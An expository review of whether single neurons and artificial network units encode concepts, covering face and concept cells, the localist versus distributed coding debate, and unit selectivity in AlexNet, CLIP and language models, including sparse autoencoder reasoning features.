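The search does not require a theory of what the neuron encodes or categories such as "face" or "hand". The final images activated neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural pictures did. Ponce and colleagues describe them as complex combinations of shapes, colours and textures, some of which resembled animals or familiar people, while others fitted no obvious category. Neurons also responded more strongly to new pictures that more closely resembled the evolved image, so the result applied beyond a single odd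 picture.

In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used the method to look for non-face images that activate face cells. They chose cells that responded, on average, more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects. The evolved images activated these cells as effectively as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 26 spikes per second above its normal rate in response to human faces and 64 above it in response to its evolved images.

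The researchers then asked people whether each image contained a face, and separately asked them to rate how face-like it was from 1 to 5. They also had the generator copy real photographs to check whether it was bad at drawing faces.

| Image | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a face | 94% | 4.9 |
| Generator's copy of a face | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for a face cell | 19% | 1.6 |
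| Evolved for another cell | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photograph of another object | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator could draw recognisable faces, but the search usually produced other images. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that are common in faces rather than to the idea of a face. They acknowledge that the monkeys may have seen faces where people did not, because the study recorded from monkeys but questioned humans. These images are unlike anything a monkey normally sees, so a cell that fires to them could still have high precision for faces in daily life. The images are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that face cells respond only to faces than against the claim that the cells are useful for detecting faces.

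The search may also favour the early part of the response. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, average firing to faces peaked at 93 milliseconds, just before the switch. An algorithm that rewards strong firing could find images that suit the general code but never trigger the face-specific one. Researchers could test this by showing evolved images to face cells and checking whether the switch still occurs.

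### What the search can still miss

When the neuron's firing guides the image generator, the experimenter no longer chooses the pictures, but the generator still limits which pictures can appear. Researchers trained it to recreate photographs from the activations those photographs produce in an artificial network. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, it can also make a vast range of shapes and textures that resemble no particular object. But it cannot make photorealistic pictures, so a neuron that depends on very fine detail might respond more strongly to an image the generator cannot produce.

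The search also tends to find only one of the patterns a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires 60 spikes to one pattern and 50 to an unrelated one. Once a few pictures start to resemble the first pattern, they produce the most spikes, and the algorithm builds the next generation from them. Pictures resembling the second pattern disappear, so the final image doesn't show that the neuron responds to that pattern too. Starting again from different random lists might reveal the second pattern, but the researcher cannot know how many restarts would be enough.

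Even the image that activates a neuron most strongly can be a poor guide to its other responses. When Bardon and colleagues asked people to describe images evolved to activate face cells in one word, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14%, and only 4% said "face". Someone who saw only these images would rarely have guessed that the cells respond strongly to faces.

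## If a cell responds to several things, does it still encode a concept?

Few researchers would claim that a face cell stands for a single person, but some still make that claim about human concept cells, many of which respond to more than one thing. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, even the best-known concept cell, the Jennifer Aniston neuron, also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, although Aniston was not in the picture.

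Recordings of a neuron responding to several things do not settle what it encodes. In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* that such recordings are compatible with localist coding, in which one cell stands for one familiar thing. On his view, a cell can respond to several things and still stand for only one. The alternative is distributed coding, in which each thing has a pattern of activity across many cells, and each cell takes part in many patterns.

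### One cell for one thing

Bowers's argument has two premises. The first is that some neurons respond strongly to one familiar face, word or object out of all those tested. The second is that localist units can respond to other things too, so a few extra responses don't rule out localist coding. A well-known computer model of reading, with units for strokes, letters and words, illustrates the second premise. The word "blur" strongly activates its own unit, but also partly activates the unit for "blue", which shares three of its letters. The "blue" unit still stands for "blue" because its connections match the letters of that word.

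Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, accept the second premise but use it to argue against Bowers. Most localist theories also assume that the brain has several copies of each unit. Localist and sparse distributed codes then both predict that one thing activates many cells and that one cell responds, at least slightly, to many things. This objection doesn't refute Bowers's modest claim that recordings of selective responses are compatible with localist coding, but it does mean that they give little reason to prefer localist coding to a sparse distributed code.

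They also complain that Bowers never defines what it means for a neuron to "code for" something, as opposed to responding to it. They suggest he means that the neuron is where the knowledge is stored. In the reading model, only one unit's connections hold the knowledge that "time" is a word, so deleting that unit removes the word. A list of the pictures that activate a neuron in the brain can't show whether the neuron plays this role.

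In a study of 850 neurons tested with 27 faces, one neuron responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. A localist can say that the other 849 stand for faces the experimenters didn't show. But the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces, so this explanation undermines the evidence that the neuron stands for only one face.

In the other reply, *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argue that these labels are hard to apply to real data. They place localist and distributed codes on one continuum and propose measuring sparseness instead. They also suggest that the brain may use distributed codes in primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas.

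Sparseness is useful, but it doesn't measure how the stimuli that activate a neuron are related. A neuron that responds to 50 people from the patient's village has the same sparseness as one that responds to 50 unrelated people and objects, yet only the first could plausibly encode a single concept. Plaut and McClelland use the term "perplexity" for the degree to which the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. A neuron can be very selective and still have high perplexity. In rodents, for instance, a hippocampal neuron can respond to completely different places in two very similar environments.

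### Two artificial memories

Collins and Jin compare two computer models that show how misleading a count of responses can be.

The first, by John Hopfield, has 1,000 units that describe people using 50 properties, each with 20 possible values. Each unit represents one value of one property, so any person activates 50 units, or 5% of them, and no unit represents a person. But if an experimenter tests the units with ten people whose properties are random, about 32% of the units will respond to exactly one person and 9% to two or more. Of the units that respond at all, 79% will therefore appear to encode one individual.

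The second model, by Baum, Moody and Wilczek, has a dedicated unit for each memory. The unit compares the 50 active inputs with the 50 stored in its memory and fires if enough of them match. A complete match scores 50, and an unrelated input scores 2.5 on average. If the threshold is 10, a quarter of the memory is enough to make the unit fire, because it scores 12.5. If the memory is of a scene with two actresses, and each supplies a quarter of the memory's features, the unit will fire to either actress alone, although it stands for only one memory.

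Counting the things a cell responds to would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases. Collins and Jin suggest asking whether those things are related. They should be in a localist memory, even if the relation isn't obvious, but in a purely distributed code they may share only lower-level features.

Collins and Jin argue that localist memory, which gives each thing its own cell, is less wasteful than often claimed. Critics object that 300 cells that are either on or off can form 2^300 patterns but could stand for only 300 things if each had its own cell. Collins and Jin reply that this ignores the connections needed to store what a person knows about each thing. If 5,000 memories each contain 10,000 bits of information, and each connection between neurons stores about one bit, the brain needs 50 million connections. At 10,000 connections per neuron, that takes 5,000 neurons, so giving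 each memory its own neuron requires no extra neurons. Memories with much less information would still need fewer neurons if they shared them, so the calculation shows that localist memory is feasible, not that the brain uses it.

### The argument from discovery

Quian Quiroga and colleagues doubted in 2005 that each neuron responds to only one thing. If it did, a hundred pictures would almost never include the thing a given neuron responds to, yet researchers often find pictures that activate neurons. But this doesn't show that any particular neuron responds to many things, because researchers record from hundreds of neurons and then pick out those that responded. With that many neurons, some could respond even if each one responds to very few things.

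If 1,000 neurons each respond to ten things out of 10,000, about 92 of them will respond in a session with 97 randomly chosen pictures, 88 of them to exactly one picture. A researcher might see that one of these 88 responded to about 1% of the pictures and conclude that it responds to about 100 things, even though it responds to only ten. This population is close to the ultra-sparse group that Magyar and Collins inferred from recordings in the hippocampus.

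The argument works better when applied to the whole population. If all 1,194 units in those recordings had been single neurons that each responded to one thing out of 10,000, only about 12 should have responded to at least one of the 97 pictures, but 175 did. Even if two-thirds of the units were pairs of neurons, the expected number would rise only to about 19.

A defender of one-concept cells could reply that researchers choose pictures of things that matter to the patient, which may have more dedicated cells than average. If each had ten times as many, about 116 of the 1,194 units should have responded, close to the 113 that responded to exactly one picture. But this wouldn't explain the other 62 units, which responded to two or more. To explain those, the defender would have to assume a second group of less selective neurons, which Collins and Jin expect to find alongside any localist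 memory.

Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 things to which a neuron was estimated to respond might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland show that this can't be right, because Waydo and colleagues estimated the share of distinct things that activate a neuron. If each neuron responded to only one thing, that share would be one divided by the number of things the patient knows, so a share of 0.2% would mean that the patient knows only 500 things. The lowest estimate that Magyar and Collins fitted to the hippocampal data, 0.06%, raises that number to about 1,700. This is still far too few, unless a picture brings several concepts to mind at once or the electrodes miss many silent neurons.

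### Three readings of the Kudrow response

The Aniston neuron might represent a broader concept, such as the cast of *Friends*. It might represent Aniston and have come to respond to Kudrow too because the patient associated the two. Or, as Magyar and Collins suggest, it might represent a particular memory, such as an episode of a show in which Aniston appeared. In their account, a picture might activate many memories, of which the patient consciously recalls only one, much as a search engine query brings up many items and the user opens one.

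All three readings fit the responses to Aniston and Kudrow, but they make different predictions about pictures the patient hasn't seen in the test.

| Reading | What else should activate the neuron | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Broader concept: the cast of *Friends* | The rest of the cast | People linked to Aniston only outside the series |
| Learned association with Aniston | Whatever the patient connects with her, inside or outside the series | Cast members the patient doesn't connect with her |
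| Memory of one scene | Other parts of the scene, such as the room | Cast members who weren't in the scene |

None of the three easily explains why the neuron did not fire when Aniston appeared with Brad Pitt. She was still a member of the cast, and patients who knew her might well have associated her with her husband. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, suggest that one person in a picture can outshine another. That is possible, but it doesn't always happen, since a neuron described earlier fired in response to Prince William, to Kate Middleton and to the two together. Unless researchers can predict when one person will outshine another, this explanation could be used to explain away any missing response.

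The neuron that fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren is a better test, because the patient was also shown Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in the *Rocky* films, but the neuron did not respond to Stallone. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as evidence of an association based on experience, because a neuron for the characters of *Rocky* should have responded to him too. The response to both Mr. T and Lundgren also counts against a memory of watching one particular film, since Mr. T was in *Rocky III* and Lundgren in *Rocky IV*.

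However, the result rules out only one broader concept. Mr. T and Lundgren both played Rocky's opponents, so "Rocky's opponents" fits all three results. If the cell encodes that concept, it should also respond to Carl Weathers, who played the opponent in the first two films. Under the association reading, it should respond to Weathers only if this patient linked him with the other two.

### Cells that acquire a second stimulus

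Researchers can create new associations instead of guessing at old ones. In an experiment by Ison and colleagues (2015), patients learned to pair things they had not previously associated. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, MTL neurons rapidly encoded these new associations, so a neuron that had responded to one member of a pair could begin responding to the other.

This is much better evidence than a relation that someone notices after the recording, because the researchers chose the pairs and could predict the second response. The cell is also unlikely to have already encoded a broader concept that covered both things, since they had nothing obvious in common before the experiment.

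A neuron might respond to the second picture only because the picture brings the first one to mind. In that case, the new response should come later than the original. In about half the cases, the researchers found no significant difference in timing, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga interpret as a change in the neuron's own tuning. This is plausible, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that the timing is equal, and the explanation doesn't cover the other half. The neuron might also represent the new memory of having seen the pair, since Kolibius and colleagues reported hippocampal neurons that respond to whole remembered episodes.

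De Falco and colleagues (2016) examined longer-lasting associations and found that MTL neurons also respond to things the patient already associated with each other. In other recordings that Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe, neurons fired in similar patterns to both members of an associated pair. If the two responses are identical, that neuron's firing alone cannot show which member was present. This is a problem for Bowers, whose definition of localist coding requires that a single unit's output be interpretable. The output might still identify the pair, but then the neuron represents the pair and not either member.

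### Can any set of responses count as a concept?

With enough imagination, people can find something in common between almost any two things. If a neuron responds to Aniston, researchers can call it an Aniston neuron. If it also responds to Kudrow, they can call it a *Friends* neuron, and if it then responds to a lamp, they can say it encodes the evening when the patient watched *Friends* beside that lamp. Each description may be correct, but if researchers can change the concept after every response, no response can count against the claim that the neuron encodes a concept.

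*An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), Asim Roy's defence of localist coding, starts with a strict definition, in which a grandmother cell represents a specific, complex concept regardless of how it is presented. Roy then argues that categories such as animals and houses are also complex concepts, so neurons that respond to categories count as grandmother cells too. His examples include human neurons that respond to animals, faces or houses, and mouse neurons that respond to nests. Calling these neurons grandmother cells makes the grandmother-cell claim much harder to test, because a response to one dog and responses to many dogs would both support it.

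Plaut and McClelland ask what counts as "one thing". They imagine a piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning. He had never encountered that piece before, so he can't have recognised it using a cell already dedicated to it. If he used a cell for toast in general, localist theorists must decide whether buttered toast, burnt toast and toast with Marmite have cells of their own. Any set of categories they choose will lose some differences that matter. And if every piece of toast he has ever eaten has its own cell, he must recognise the next piece using many of these cells together, which is no longer localist coding.

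In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers says that grandmother cell theory was always about familiar items, and that nobody proposed dedicated cells for unfamiliar words or faces. Bowers, Martin and Gale also say, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, that the issue is how the brain identifies familiar stimuli. This is a reasonable complaint about experiments that show animals photographs of strangers. It is less relevant to concept cells, because patients usually saw people and places they knew. It also doesn't solve the toast problem, since toast is familiar even when a particular piece is not. Individual people are the best case for localist coding because the boundaries between them are usually clear, as Plaut and McClelland acknowledge.

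Researchers can test the claim if they decide what counts as related before they look at the responses. Suppose patients rate pairs of pictures in advance and consider one random pair in five to be related. If one neuron responds to two related pictures, this is weak evidence of a shared concept, because a random pair would be related 20% of the time. But if ten neurons each respond to two pictures and eight of the ten pairs are related, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance is less than one in 10,000. If only two of the ten pairs were related, the number expected by chance, the responses would give no reason to think the neurons encode single concepts.

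Some evidence counts against a shared concept. In Cao and colleagues' face study, 19 of the 62 neurons compared followed neither the patients' ratings of association nor visual similarity. The ratings could have missed a private memory that connected the faces, but anyone who argues this needs to say what the memory is and what else should activate the neuron.

### A light that controls nothing

Even a neuron that responded to only one concept might not help anyone recognise that concept. In *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing*, Thomas and French imagine a machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. A coloured light shows which dish is coming. The light is perfectly selective, but removing it would not change what the machine serves.

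The main evidence comes from 219 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys trained to distinguish pictures of trees from pictures of other things. A computer program identified which kind of picture a monkey had seen from the neurons' activity, and was right 83% of the time on average. Leaving out 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things did not significantly change the program's accuracy, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both and preferred one made it much less accurate.

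The selective neurons had high precision but low recall. Each "tree" neuron fired only to trees, but not to all of them. Each broadly tuned neuron provided weaker evidence about any one picture but was informative about more pictures, so the program could combine these neurons' responses more effectively.

Thomas and French conclude that selective neurons contribute little to recognition. The experiment gives this some support, but the researchers removed the neurons from the analysis, not from the monkey's brain. If several groups of neurons carry the same information, a program can lose one group and still perform well, even if the monkey relies on that group. The results for the broadly tuned neurons likewise show only which neurons the program needed. Because trees are a broad category, the experiment also provides little evidence about neurons that respond to familiar individuals.

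Thomas and French describe three ways in which grandmother cells might connect to the neurons that control behaviour. They might have no connection. They might provide almost the only connection, so that losing a few of them would make a person unable to recognise one thing. Or they might work alongside many less selective neurons, which could take over if the grandmother cells were lost. Thomas and French think the third arrangement is the most likely. In that case, it would be very hard to show that the selective cells matter, because removing them would change little even if they normally contribute.

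Roy points to an experiment in which patients controlled a computer using four of their MTL neurons. Each neuron responded to a different picture. The patient saw two of the pictures on top of each other and tried to make one clearer by thinking about it, while the computer adjusted the display according to the neurons' firing. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. Another 66 trials ran out of time, and in the remaining 202 the wrong picture became clearer.

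This is good evidence that patients can activate concept cells through thought alone. But it doesn't answer the objection about the light, because the computer used the neurons' firing, and the experiment doesn't show that the rest of the brain does. It also doesn't show that each neuron represents one concept. A neuron that also fired when the patient thought of 50 other people would have worked just as well, provided none of them was in the competing picture.

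### Why the idea lasted

Barwich argues that the grandmother cell hypothesis survived because it combined three ideas that already had experimental support: neurons respond selectively, specialised neurons cluster in particular areas, and cells at later stages of visual processing respond to more complex things. A cell for one's grandmother seemed a natural next step. It was also easier to imagine than a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons, and in the 1970s even sceptics had no good alternative.

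Barwich argues that the grandmother cell idea failed because researchers never turned the metaphor into a precise scientific term. They did not agree on whether a grandmother cell should respond only to sight or also to sounds and smells, or on how it should respond as a person's appearance changes over decades. As a result, people could use the same name for different explanations. Roy's 2020 commentary on Barwich disputes that the idea has failed. Barwich says that neuroscientists have largely forgotten it without disproving it, which is understandable, since its supporters and critics don't agree on what would disprove it.

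## Do concept units in artificial networks survive wider testing?

Researchers can run every input in a dataset through an artificial network and record how every unit responds. With a patient, they have time to test only some of the things the patient knows, and their electrodes reach only some neurons. It is still uncertain whether the dataset covers a wide enough range of inputs.

### Checking every pattern

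A set of photographs is always a sample, because someone can always take another. Gale and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by using a small task with 500 binary patterns in ten classes. They could compare a unit's activations for all 50 members of one class with its activations for the other 450 patterns.

Gale and colleagues designed their patterns so that a unit could identify a class from a single block of digits. Each class had its own block of 50 positions, all of which held a 1 in every member of the class. Elsewhere, about a third of the digits were 1s, placed at random. A unit that added up the digits in one block would therefore get 50 for every member of that class and about 17 for a typical member of another. It would easily pass their selectivity test, which allows no overlap between the unit's activations for one class and its activations for everything else. If a unit's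 activations were randomly ordered, the chance that all 50 members of a class would rank highest is less than one in 10^69, so the selective units they found did not arise by chance.

The selective units depended on the shortcut. As the researchers randomly switched off more digits in each block, fewer of these units appeared, and none appeared when about 40% were off. They were also much rarer when the network had a separate output unit for each class. Image classifiers have such outputs, so Gale and colleagues predicted that perfectly selective units would be very unlikely in the layer just before the output.

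Some units were selective in reverse, with lower activation for every member of one class than for any pattern outside it. An experimenter looking only for strong responses would conclude that such a unit had nothing to do with the class.

### A Monarch butterfly unit

Image classifiers seemed to contradict the prediction. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that networks trained only to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms, had developed units that detect objects. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked people what the critical parts of those images showed. If those parts showed a lamp in 50 of the 60 images, the unit had a precision of 83%. They counted any unit above 75% as an object detector.

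In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin, Bowers and two other researchers tested such claims on all of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. They applied several measures of selectivity to the same units. The table shows how each measure works and its value for a unit that responds to Monarch butterflies.

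| Measure | How to calculate it | Monarch unit |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Check whether the lowest activation for the class exceeds the highest for anything else | No |
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the class | 98% |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (average for the class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages) | 0.92 |
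| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than every other image does | Below 5% |
| Recall at 95% precision | The same, but allowing 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes | At least 7.7% |
| Maximum informedness | Highest value, at any threshold, of recall + specificity − 1 | 0.82 |

Specificity is the share of images from other classes that stay below the threshold.

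The same 60 images give both precision and recall. Of these, 59 show Monarchs, so precision is 59/60, or 98%, and the unit is clearly a Monarch detector on the 2014 criterion. But the dataset has 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so recall at this threshold is only 59/1,241, or about 5%. The other 95% of the butterflies activate the unit less strongly, and 72 of them don't activate it at all.

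CCMAS gives the unit a high score for a different reason, which is that about 83% of all the images don't activate it. Monarchs produce an average activation of 39.2, and a score of 0.92 implies that the other images average about 1.6, since (39.2 − 1.6)/(39.2 + 1.6) = 0.92. About 120,000 images of other things do activate the unit, but the many zeros keep the second average low.

A unit can have high CCMAS scores for unrelated classes. One AlexNet unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most. A unit that responded only to a single image of a maypole would score 1, the maximum, for maypoles.

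Maximum informedness combines the share of Monarch images a unit misses with the share of other images it wrongly responds to, but there are far more of the other images. Suppose the Monarch unit's score of 0.82 comes from a recall of 90% and a specificity of 92%. The unit would then respond to about 1,100 Monarch images and about 58,000 of the roughly 720,000 others, so around 98% of the images above the threshold would show something else. The researchers report that the actual figure for this unit is above 99%.

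That precision depends on the mix of images. If half the images showed Monarchs, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 92%. The low recall is stronger evidence against the label, because adding or removing images of other things doesn't change how many Monarchs pass a given threshold.

### How selective were the best units?

None of the AlexNet units passed the strict test. In the layer just before the output, 14 units had a precision above 90% and 1,487 had a CCMAS score above 0.9, but the highest recall at perfect precision in the whole study was 8%, for another Monarch unit. Recall at perfect precision is a harsh measure because a single unusual photograph among 720,000 can sharply lower a unit's score. However, the results at 95% precision were similar.

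The researchers also showed people images that a generator had made to activate each unit strongly. For 59% of output units, at least 80% of the people who judged a panel of these images saw a common object in it. The same was true for only 4.3% of units in one hidden layer and 3.1% in another. When people did agree on an object for a hidden unit, it matched the class of the photograph that most activated the unit only 34% of the time in the first of these layers and 23% in the second.

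Units in later networks did no better. Other researchers had identified bus detectors in two of these networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with a method called Network Dissection. The method takes the area of an image that activates a unit and the area that shows a bus, then divides their overlap by the total area they cover. The unit counts as a detector if the result exceeds 0.04. If the two areas are the same size, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough.

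The unit with the highest selectivity score for a class may still respond most strongly to other images. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the top-scoring bus unit had an average activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images, which gives a CCMAS score of 0.52. Yet none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly was from a bus class. Among all the supposed bus detectors in the three networks tested, the highest precision was 58%.

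Some of these false alarms may be correct detections, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. If a bus unit responds to a bus in a street scene labelled "traffic light", the response counts as a false alarm. The 2014 raters looked at the relevant part of each image and could have avoided this mistake. But incomplete labels can't explain the Monarch unit's low recall, because every photograph it missed had the right label.

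The researchers accept that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that, to count as one, a unit might have to respond to most members of a class, and to members more often than to anything else, at some threshold. They conclude that the hidden units they examined don't qualify. The Monarch unit probably responds to some feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. In a separate study, removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching class most.

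### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and East Africa

The most striking parallel with concept cells came a year later from CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match internet images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described a unit that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders and to an image of the word "spider". They compared it with the unit in the human brain that responded to Halle Berry. They found no Jennifer Aniston unit, but a unit for *Friends* responded to her.

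CLIP's units were easier to interpret than AlexNet's. Of 50 units sampled from a late layer, the researchers judged 38 interpretable, nine responsive to several unrelated things, and three uninterpretable. With such a small sample, the interpretable share could plausibly be from 64% to 88%. The researchers based these judgements on artificial images and on the images and words that most activated each unit, so the results do not show how the units respond to the rest of the dataset.

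The team tested a few units much more thoroughly. They collected about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump unit to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Among images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit was therefore highly precise, but only at a very high threshold and for a broad label that includes his slogans and symbols.

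The researchers also searched the internet for photographs of 11 public figures giving speeches at microphones. The similar settings help to separate the unit's response to Trump from any response to podiums and suits. Photographs of Trump produced the strongest activations, but those of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, also activated the unit. Images of rainbow flags and Martin Luther King Jr pushed its activation well below zero. The researchers first noticed this negative response in only four images, then confirmed it with 20 new ones found by searching for "black rights" and "gay rights".

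An East Africa unit responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. A researcher would call it a unit for a region at a high threshold, but might call it a unit for an ethnic group at a lower one.

Other units responded to things that were only superficially related. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. An angel unit responded to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. If a patient's neuron had responded this way, researchers might have attributed it to a private memory, but CLIP has no personal history beyond its training data, and researchers can test it with as many new pictures as they like.

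The claim that these units respond across photographs, drawings and text therefore held up well on new images. The new images did not support the idea that each unit responds to only one thing, but Goh and colleagues never claimed this. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the units to topics and avoids the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into them. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units, not with a separate unit for each person.

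Responding to text can also make a network misclassify images. When the researchers covered a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod", CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. In a brain recording, a response to a written name counts as evidence of a concept, but here the word overrode the animal in the picture.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported similar units in a model whose main component had learned only from text. Changing the activity of these units can remove a concept from the model's captions, which is evidence that the model uses them. A list of images that activate the units can't provide this evidence.

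### Picking units by contrast

Many studies of networks now start with a concept and look for units that fit it. Researchers run two sets of inputs through the network, one with the concept and one without, and keep the units whose activations differ most. They can search millions of units this way, but the result depends heavily on how well the two sets match apart from the concept.

Researchers found face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet. The contrast between faces and other objects must have picked out units whose random weights happened to make them respond to the shapes or shading of faces. A contrast between pictures with two dots and pictures with eight could similarly pick out units that seem to encode number but respond to the total dark area. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the units on new pictures in which eight small dots cover the same area as two large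 ones.

Choosing a fixed share of units makes the problem worse. Suppose a language model has 100,000 units and none of them distinguishes between two sets of stories. By chance, about 1,000 would still respond significantly more to the first set at the 1% level. A researcher who keeps the top 1% would always end up with 1,000 "concept units". To find out whether they are more than noise, the researcher has to test them on stories that weren't used to choose them.

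### Language units and belief units

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during a task that involves language with activity during one that doesn't. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025, first released in 2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues adapted this method to find language units in language models. Disabling those units damaged the models' performance on language tasks. The researchers also used a very small set of stories to look for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, but found no strong evidence of them.

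Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the belief units in 11 language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They used ten stories in which a character has a false belief and ten in which a photograph shows an outdated scene. Both kinds of story require keeping track of something that is no longer true, but only the first involves a mind. With ten stories of each kind, a unit could also count as a belief unit because it responds to the word "thinks", or to a character who leaves a room and comes back.

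Disabling the belief units, the 1% with the strongest responses, did not lower scores on three theory-of-mind tests with other questions significantly more than disabling random units or those with the weakest responses. Disabling units chosen by a contrast between hard and easy arithmetic lowered scores more than disabling the belief units on all three tests.

The comparison with the weakest units is less informative because units with very low activation can still carry information, as the reversed units in Gale and colleagues' networks show, and disabling them can remove it. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the contrast between stories did not isolate units that matter especially for reasoning about beliefs.

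Jamaa and colleagues called for broader stimulus sets, and Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues built one for *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026). It covers false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility, with 100 new stories for each condition. They also selected units by a stricter rule, common in brain imaging, that combines several contrasts instead of pooling all the stories. With this larger set, they did find causal evidence of theory-of-mind units, but they describe their evidence that models use the same mechanisms to interpret indirect language as only suggestive.

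Most of the improvement in coverage probably comes from the four subjects rather than the hundred stories. GPT-5 wrote all the stories from a few examples, so it could have repeated the same differences in phrasing between belief and control stories throughout the set. The researchers found that, in all but one condition, the new stories broadly resembled the originals used in brain scans. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 changed the subject matter, but a unit could still respond to a difference in wording that is also present in the originals.

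Claims about grammar units have held up across a much wider range of material. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) reports that language models use overlapping units for different kinds of grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. The pattern also appeared in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Units that responded only to particular English words could not produce this result.

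### Reasoning features and the word "wait"

Researchers often study a language model through a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a small number of active components, called features. Several studies compared step-by-step reasoning with other text and labeled the features whose activity differed most "reasoning features". But reasoning text also contains characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore", and the features might respond to these words alone. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how many do in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

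They argue that sparse autoencoders favour such cues because of how they are trained. In their simplified model, a reasoning passage produces the activation

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as "wait", and g is variation spread at random over many other directions. Training penalises the autoencoder for every active component. The best solution shrinks each component towards zero by a fixed amount, and drops any component smaller than that amount.

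Suppose a and b are both 1 and the fixed amount is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the rest of the passage is spread over four directions, each has a typical size of 0.5, and about half of the total squared strength survives. With 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1 and about 1% survives, so the autoencoder would keep the word and lose almost everything else. Ma and colleagues present this as a reason to run the tests, not as a full account of how autoencoders learn.

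Their experiment covered six language models in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. It worked as follows:

1. They compared passages of reasoning with general text and kept the 100 features whose activations differed most.
2. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning passages.
3. They inserted a few of these into general text. One version added three words, another added two word pairs or one three-word phrase, and another added words along with the context that usually came before them.
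4. They measured how much the feature's activation rose, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread.

Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded significantly to the inserted words. The upper figure overstates the result because it includes effects as small as d = 0.2. At that effect size, if activations are normally distributed, an altered passage would activate the feature more than an unaltered one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by whichever insertion method had the largest effect, which gives small effects several chances to reach the threshold.

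Large effects (d of at least 0.8) are better evidence. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect from the inserted words. Across all 14, 44% of features showed a large effect and 26% showed no notable effect.

The features were also only moderately good at identifying reasoning. Their average d for the original contrast was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a reasoning passage would activate a typical feature more than a general passage about 68% to 77% of the time. For many features, inserting a few words had about as large an effect as a whole passage of reasoning.

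### Counterexamples made to order

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of text that activated each feature and asked it to guess the pattern. The model then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and rephrased the original reasoning to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages. A rephrased passage counted against it if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

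None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 as false positives with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". Unlike a random sample, this method can find inputs nobody would have thought to include in a stimulus set.

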